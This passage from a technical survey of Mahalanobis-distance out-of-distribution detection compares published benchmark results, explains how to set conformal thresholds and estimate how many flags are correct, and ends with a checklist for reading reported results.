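The 2022 comparison by Maciejewski and colleagues gave early evidence that the covariance itself can be the wrong choice. They tested a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. LOF (local outlier factor) compares the density of training points around an input with the density around its neighbours. The table gives AUROC.

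| Score | ResNet: street numbers | ResNet: CIFAR-100 | DenseNet: street numbers | DenseNet: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 93.0 | 87.4 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| Class variances only | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 69.8 |
| Mahalanobis, class covariances | 89.3 | 85.9 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 91.1 | 78.2 | 81.8 | 65.7 |
| LOF | 93.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 73.4 |

Each score did clearly worse than the best one in at least one column, and Maciejewski and colleagues concluded that none is superior in general. The shared-covariance score was the worst of the five on both near-OOD tests. LOF was within 2.4 points of the best score in every column, but at the usual threshold it rejected only 81% of random-noise images for the DenseNet, while the Mahalanobis scores rejected all of them. The two networks differ in training data as well as architecture, so the differences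 between their results can't be attributed to architecture.

Detectors based on the density around an input do not always outperform Mahalanobis distance. In newer tests by Janiak and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour detector averaged an FPR95 of 42.3%, worse than the plain Mahalanobis score.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detector will suit a network. Their comparison, first posted in November 2025 and revised since, covers four image datasets, convolutional networks and transformers. It also covers three training methods: an extra head that learns confidence, a loss that lets the network request the correct label for a penalty, and a loss that lets it abstain. They measured each network's neural collapse with eight quantities and ranked the detectors.

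On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD inputs, and scores based on feature geometry caught up as the inputs became less similar to the training data. On fine-tuned transformers, scores based on the error left after reconstructing the features did best. Scores that use class prototypes and decision boundaries did better on more collapsed networks. Detectors tended to rank similarly on networks with similar collapse measurements, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70.

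They then trained a simple model on the VGG-13 results to use the eight measurements to recommend a shortlist of detectors, and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. The average gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available one was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed detector. That comparison favours the shortlist, because adding detectors to a list can't widen the gap, and the builder still has to choose one from it. Their ranking measures also count the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs, so the results don't translate directly into AUROC or FPR95.

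The studies agree that detection depends as much on the features as on the score. Janiak and colleagues found that accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring the features, as did Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier. The studies don't agree on any single property that makes features good for detection. Ray attributes poor detection to tightly clustered classes, while Harun and colleagues attribute good detection to them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the tightness of the classes changes which detector works best.

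### What to compute before relying on the detector

No measurement made only on in-distribution data can show that detection will work, though such measurements can show that a network is a poor candidate or that the fit needs repair. Two networks could produce identical features for every in-distribution input but place out-of-distribution inputs in different regions, and every number below would be the same for both.

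1. Divide the average distance of held-out inputs to their own class mean by the same average for the training inputs. The formula for held-out distances in the section on fitting gives the ratio to expect from estimation error alone, such as 1.04 for 50,000 inputs, ten classes and 2,048 features. A much larger ratio means that the network packs its training inputs too tightly, and the covariance should come from inputs that it didn't train on, if there are enough. A ratio near the expected value doesn't rule out a poor layer or uninformative directions.
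2. Compute the standard deviation of the logarithm of those held-out distances. For Gaussian classes with equal covariances it is about √(2/d), or 0.05 with 768 features, and a threshold that accepts 95% of inputs is then about 1.09 times the median distance. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the threshold is about 1.64 times the median, and an unfamiliar input has to be that much farther away to be caught. Large values call for the checks on norms and class widths. Scaling can lower this number and still hurt detection if the norm was informative.
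3. Compute the collapse measure tr(Σ̂ B⁺)/C on the training features, then again on held-out features measured from the training means. A large difference confirms the problem in step 1 within the directions that separate the classes. The measure can't tell whether new classes land between the known means or on top of one of them.
4. Compute P(β) over the grid and note the β that the rule picks. If it is close to 0, scaling to length one may do harm. The value of P itself is useful only for comparing candidate networks of equal width on the same data, and then as weak evidence.
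5. Score the stand-in anomalies with β = 0, β = 1 and the chosen β, and with a nearest-neighbour distance and the maximum softmax probability. If the nearest-neighbour distance wins on every kind of anomaly, the shared covariance doesn't suit this network. If the softmax probability wins as well, another network is a better investment than another correction.

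## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A Mahalanobis score only ranks inputs, so a system needs a threshold to act on it. Builders usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts a fixed share of in-distribution inputs, often 95%, because they are sure to have in-distribution data but don't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### Choosing the threshold from held-out data

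If a class is exactly Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, the squared distance of its members to the class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. With 768 features, a threshold of about 834 should therefore accept 95% of familiar inputs. Setting the threshold this way needs no extra data, but it fails if the features aren't Gaussian. For example, if the logarithm of the squared distance had the same median but a standard deviation of 0.3, instead of the 0.05 expected for Gaussian features, a threshold of 834 would reject 39% of familiar inputs.

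The distances of the training inputs are also a poor guide, because they are smaller than those of new inputs. The threshold should therefore come from held-out data:

1. Set aside n in-distribution inputs that played no part in training the network, fitting the Gaussians or choosing any setting, such as the layer, the ridge or the exponent β.
2. Score them with the same code that will run in the deployed system.
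3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the share of familiar inputs the system can afford to flag by mistake, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. Flag a new input if its score is above that value.

With 1,000 held-out inputs and α = 0.05, k is 951, whereas an ordinary 95% quantile would take the 950th score. This correction makes the threshold conformal, which guarantees that the detector accepts a new familiar input with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution of the scores.

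The proof assumes that the n held-out scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The detector accepts the input if this rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n + 1), and k was chosen to make that at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise the probability. For α = 0.05, k exceeds n when n is below 19, so no finite threshold has the guarantee. For α = 0.01, the builder needs at least 99 held-out inputs.

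The guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all the held-out sets the builder might have drawn. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the actual rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points around 5%. With 100 inputs, the standard deviation is 2.1 points, so a builder aiming for 5% could easily get 2% or 9%.

Exchangeability is a strong requirement. It fails if the deployed camera, hospital or season differs from those in the held-out data, or if the held-out inputs come in related groups. Ten thousand frames from ten videos may give little more information about how a new video will score than ten frames, one from each video. The builder should keep all the data from one patient, video or site on the same side of the split and judge the threshold's precision by the number of groups, not frames.

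A detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs overall may accept only 60% of those in one class. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class fixes this. Each threshold uses only the held-out inputs that the network assigns to that class, so the same proof applies within each predicted class. With 50 held-out inputs in a class, k is 49, and the detector accepts on average 96% of the inputs assigned to that class, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

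The guarantee also doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy it and detect nothing, so the builder has to measure detection separately.

Published FPR95 figures don't show whether a threshold will keep working after deployment. Müller and Hein follow the usual practice of setting the threshold on the test set itself, so that it accepts 95% of the in-distribution images. If in-distribution inputs scored higher a month after deployment, the false-alarm rate would rise, but the published figure wouldn't reflect the increase.

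### How many of the flags are right

The lowest FPR95 that Müller and Hein report on NINCO is 18.4%. If a system with that detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, it flags about 82 of the 100 OOD inputs. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, or 495, so about one in seven of its 577 flags is correct.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
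|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | 500 of 9,990 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 82 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 14% |
| 10% | 816 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 64% |

With 1% OOD inputs, a better detector raises the share of correct flags only slightly. On the network where the better detector had an FPR95 of 18.4%, the plain Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 34.6%. Using the plain score would lower the share of correct flags only from 14% to 12%, because the number of false alarms stays at 495.

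Raising the threshold reduces false alarms. If a threshold that accepts 99% of familiar inputs still catches 60 of the 100 OOD inputs, the system flags 159 inputs, 38% of them correctly. Compared with the 95% threshold, this saves 418 reviews and misses 22 more OOD inputs, so it is the better choice if missing an OOD input is less harmful than doing 19 more reviews. FPR95 isn't enough to make this choice, because it gives the detection rate at only one threshold. A builder who can't accept 5% false alarms should measure the detection rate at the threshold the system will use.

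Builders rarely know the share of OOD inputs in advance. They can estimate it from the share of inputs flagged, F, if they know the false-alarm rate α and the detection rate T:

π = (F − α) / (T − α).

In the example, F is 5.77%, α is 5% and T is 81.6%, which gives π = 1%. But if the threshold came from 1,000 held-out inputs, the uncertainty of 0.7 percentage points in α alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 0.9 points, so 1% is barely distinguishable from zero. T is also unknown for anomalies that the builder hasn't tested. Having people check a random sample of the flagged inputs is more reliable.

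### How the choice of test data changes the verdict

Many early tests used pairs of small image sets, such as CIFAR-10 and street numbers. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) tested several detectors on larger images in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* They trained one ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and another on 217 classes from Places, a collection of scene photographs. They tested each network on random noise, images from the other collection and the held-out classes of its own collection, after removing the 18 classes shared by the two collections. The table gives AUROC, with the Mahalanobis score computed on the penultimate features.

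| Training data | OOD data | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Noise | 97.6 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet | Places | 82.3 | 90.6 | 59.2 |
| ImageNet | Held-out ImageNet classes | 78.5 | 85.2 | 68.9 |
| Places | Noise | 75.8 | 88.9 | 99.6 |
| Places | ImageNet | 60.4 | 49.9 | 69.3 |
| Places | Held-out Places classes | 58.9 | 47.4 | 71.4 |

The Mahalanobis score is the worst of the three on every ImageNet row and the best on every Places row. Roady and colleagues noticed that scores computed from the network's output did badly when the network classified badly, and the Places network was 55% accurate, compared with 78% for the ImageNet network. They intended the three kinds of OOD data to be increasingly hard to detect, but on ImageNet the Mahalanobis score detected the held-out classes better than the scenes.

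These results are dated, because large pretrained networks and feature scaling have since changed the ranking on ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores and found that scaling the features to length one improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on a small convolutional network and 61% on a vision transformer. The scaled score rarely reached the top group of detectors on CIFAR-sized data, but on ImageNet it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more than any other, while the unscaled score was best in 6%.

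**OOD sets that contain training classes.** Photographs collected as OOD data sometimes show an object from one of the training classes. Suppose this is true of 20% of a test set, and the detector correctly accepts 95% of those images. A detector that rejects every truly unfamiliar image would then have a measured FPR95 of 19%. One that accepts 10% of the truly unfamiliar images would measure 27%, and one that accepts 30% would measure 43%, so the gap between these two detectors shrinks from 20 points to 16. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein reported in 2023 that most of the OOD sets in common use with ImageNet have this problem, and they built NINCO to avoid it. In Müller and Hein's tests, scaling lowered the average FPR95 over 44 networks by 10.9 points on NINCO, compared with 7.6 points across all five test sets.

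Tests differ on whether an altered image of a known class counts as OOD. The OpenOOD benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has a standard setting and a "full-spectrum" one, which tests detection and generalisation together. The full-spectrum setting counts images of known classes as in-distribution even if they are blurred or in a different style. Hossain and colleagues counted corrupted ImageNet images as OOD when they tested MM++. A detector that flags blurred photographs would therefore do well in the MM++ test and badly in the full-spectrum one.

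Averaging over all OOD sets can hide a failure on one kind. Müller and Hein use two near-OOD sets and three far-OOD sets. Averaged over all five, the plain Mahalanobis score had a lower FPR95 than the largest logit (42.5% against 49.0%). On the two near-OOD sets, the largest logit was slightly better (62.0% against 62.5%), so the Mahalanobis score's whole lead came from far-OOD images.

Even two near-OOD sets can rank detectors differently. With SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis++ beat the energy score, which is computed from the logits, on NINCO (31.3% against 38.3%) but lost to it on SSB-hard (62.0% against 47.8%). SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21k, on which this network was pretrained, so the network had already seen labelled examples of the classes the test treats as unfamiliar.

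Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier computed several distances between image sets using CLIP features and clustered the results into near, middle and far groups, which they used in place of the usual labels. Images of street numbers fell into the middle group for networks trained on CIFAR and the far group for networks trained on TinyImageNet. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores were statistically tied on far-OOD data under a two-way split. With three groups, one score stood out in the middle group and two others in the far group.

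**Synthetic images.** Plain-coloured images and noise are easy to make, and they reveal failures that photographs don't. The plain Mahalanobis score on a ConvNeXtV2 failed on five of the 17 kinds of synthetic image described earlier, although its FPR95 on far-OOD photographs was only 14% to 19% on the three ConvNeXtV2 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Passing the synthetic tests is a minimum requirement, since a detector can catch every plain-coloured image and still miss new classes.

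None of these tests involves someone trying to fool the detector, and the Mahalanobis score is not a defence against a deliberate attacker.

### Comparison with other detectors

Müller and Hein (2025) compare the main alternatives on the same 44 ImageNet networks, and the table gives average FPR95. The energy score is −log Σ_c exp(f_c) over the logits f_c. GEN is a generalised entropy of the softmax probabilities. The nearest-neighbour score uses distances to training features scaled to length one. ViM combines the logits with the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main principal directions.

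| Score | NINCO | Near-OOD | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.9 | 65.6 | 52.7 |
| Energy | 58.6 | 64.0 | 53.0 |
| Largest logit | 55.2 | 62.0 | 49.0 |
| GEN | 52.0 | 60.5 | 43.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.5 | 69.5 | 48.9 |
| ViM | 54.9 | 62.7 | 41.9 |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 53.8 | 62.5 | 42.5 |
| RMD | 49.2 | 58.8 | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9 | 52.9 | 34.9 |

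Without scaling, the Mahalanobis score performs about as well as ViM and slightly worse than GEN on near-OOD images. With scaling, it beats RMD by about six to seven points on each measure and every other score in the table by at least seven. The nearest-neighbour score is the worst on near-OOD images, even though it is a natural substitute for the Mahalanobis score when features aren't Gaussian.

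On some networks, other scores beat Mahalanobis++, which the averages don't show. On a large vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, ViM had a near-OOD FPR95 of 32.0% and Mahalanobis++ 35.9%. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, ASH, which prunes and rescales the activations before computing an energy score, had an FPR95 of 40.6% over all five sets, against 44.5% for Mahalanobis++. But ASH averaged 90.7% over the 44 networks, so a score's result on one network is a poor guide to its result on another.

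The Mahalanobis score also ranks less well on small images. Müller and Hein tested eight networks trained on CIFAR-100 and found an average FPR95 of 50.9% for the nearest-neighbour score, 51.3% for ViM, 52.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 44.1% for Mahalanobis++. On a ResNet-34, the plain softmax probability (76.9%) and the plain Mahalanobis score (76.6%) performed about equally, and neither would be useful in practice.

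### A test on brain recordings

Nearly all of these comparisons use photographs. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested detectors on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. One network learned to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones on TUAB, a dataset with more than 2,300 participants. Another learned to separate healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia on CAUEEG, a dataset with 1,122 participants.

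Bomatter and Gouk made OOD data by altering the test recordings in ways that happen by accident in practice. They changed the sampling rate, shuffled the electrode channels, measured the voltages against a different reference electrode, or filtered out slow or fast activity. Each altered recording has an unaltered version, so the two groups differ only in the alteration.

The class means and shared covariance were fitted on penultimate features of validation recordings rather than training recordings, with a ridge of 10⁻⁵. The table gives AUROC at the strongest level of each change. For changes to the EEG reference, it gives the result for the version that uses a single electrode at the top of the head. SITN uses a separate generative model trained to turn random noise into EEG signals. It runs that model backwards on a new recording and checks whether the result looks like the noise used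 in training.

| Change | Softmax, TUAB | Energy, TUAB | Mahalanobis, TUAB | Mahalanobis, CAUEEG | SITN, TUAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 38.3 | 45.1 | 65.4 | 64.0 | 98.9 |
| All channels shuffled | 52.6 | 39.1 | 77.5 | 79.9 | 94.2 |
| New reference electrode | 51.7 | 43.5 | 85.1 | 92.5 | 99.8 |
| Slow activity removed (high-pass filter) | 44.6 | 68.4 | 28.5 | 15.3 | 87.2 |
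| Fast activity removed (low-pass filter) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 99.0 |

Of the scores computed from the classifier, the Mahalanobis score did best on the first three changes. On the high-pass filter it fell well below chance, and it got worse as the filter removed more of the signal. On CAUEEG, its AUROC was 26.3% with the weakest filter and 15.3% with the strongest. The filtered recordings generally scored as closer to the training data than the originals did.

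The results don't show the cause, but removing slow activity may weaken the signal and so produce smaller activations, much as blank images do. Reversing the sign of the score wouldn't help, because the AUROC of 85.1% on the new reference electrode would become 14.9%.

A builder could also flag unusually low scores by accepting only the middle 95% of held-out scores. Bomatter and Gouk tried a similar idea on the generative model, replacing its likelihood with the likelihood's distance from its typical value. This raised the AUROC from 1.6% to 97.5% on the low-pass filter, but only from 36.7% to 54.6% on the high-pass filter. They didn't try it on the Mahalanobis score, where it would work only if the filtered recordings score outside the normal range rather than towards its lower end.

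SITN clearly did better than the Mahalanobis score on every change, but it needs a second model, which was trained for 1,000,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for the classifier. Bomatter and Gouk also helped develop SITN. The comparison disadvantages the Mahalanobis score because the changes affect the signal rather than its meaning, and penultimate features tend to miss such changes. Bomatter and Gouk didn't test earlier layers or scaled features.

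Bomatter and Gouk also measured how much detection helps the classifier. They set the SITN threshold on in-distribution validation data to give 1% false alarms, and it rejected 1.5% of new in-distribution segments. On TUAB, the classifier correctly classified 80.5% of ordinary segments and 67.5% of a mixture in which half the segments had a doubled sampling rate.

| Segments the system refuses to classify | Accuracy, ordinary data | Share classified, ordinary data | Accuracy, mixture | Share classified, mixture |
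|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 100.0 | 67.5 | 100.0 |
| Those SITN flags | 80.8 | 98.5 | 80.7 | 49.5 |
| Those with a low softmax probability | 83.8 | 88.1 | 69.3 | 89.2 |
| Both | 84.1 | 86.9 | 84.1 | 43.7 |

SITN restored the accuracy on the mixture, while the softmax probability helped on ordinary data, where the errors come from ambiguous recordings. Neither did much for the other case, which supports pairing a novelty detector with a separate test for ambiguous inputs. A Mahalanobis detector couldn't have replaced SITN, because its AUROC on this change was 65.4%.

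The size of the benefit depends on mixing altered and unaltered segments equally. The figures imply that accuracy on the altered segments was about 54.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If only 1% of segments were altered, overall accuracy without a detector would be 80.2% instead of 80.5%. About 40% of the segments SITN flagged would then be altered, even though it catches nearly every altered segment. In that case, the reason to use a detector is the harm from the few wrong diagnoses, which average accuracy doesn't show.

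### Reading a reported result

- **Familiar data.** Find out which inputs count as in-distribution. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, for example, compare OOD images only with familiar images that the classifier labelled correctly. Leaving out the misclassified ones usually makes a detector look better, because they tend to be the unusual ones.
- **Unfamiliar data.** Check that someone removed images of the training classes, and whether the pretraining data included the "unfamiliar" classes. If the two groups of images went through different resizing or compression, the detector may be responding to that.
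- **Separate results.** Look for a figure for each OOD set, and read the worst one first. An average AUROC over the five changes to the TUAB recordings would be 62.1% for the Mahalanobis score, which hides the 28.5%.
- **Tuning.** Ask which data set the ridge, the layer weights, the step size and the variance weight. If it was the test anomalies or others from the same source, treat the result as an upper bound.
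- **The detector itself.** Note the layer, the scaling, the covariance estimate and the ridge. "Mahalanobis" in a results table can mean the 2018 layer ensemble or a single layer, and the two differ by more than 20 points of AUROC on some benchmarks.
- **Baselines.** A new method should beat the largest logit, a nearest-neighbour score and Mahalanobis++ on the same network. If a baseline is far below its value in other papers on a similar network, the comparison is unreliable.
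- **Sampling error.** With 500 OOD images, an FPR95 of 20% has a standard error of 1.8 points, before counting the variation between training runs. A gain of one point on one network is weak evidence.
- **Both metrics.** A high AUROC can go with an FPR95 close to 100%.
- **Cost in use.** Convert the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into numbers of right and wrong flags, using the share of OOD inputs that the system is likely to meet.
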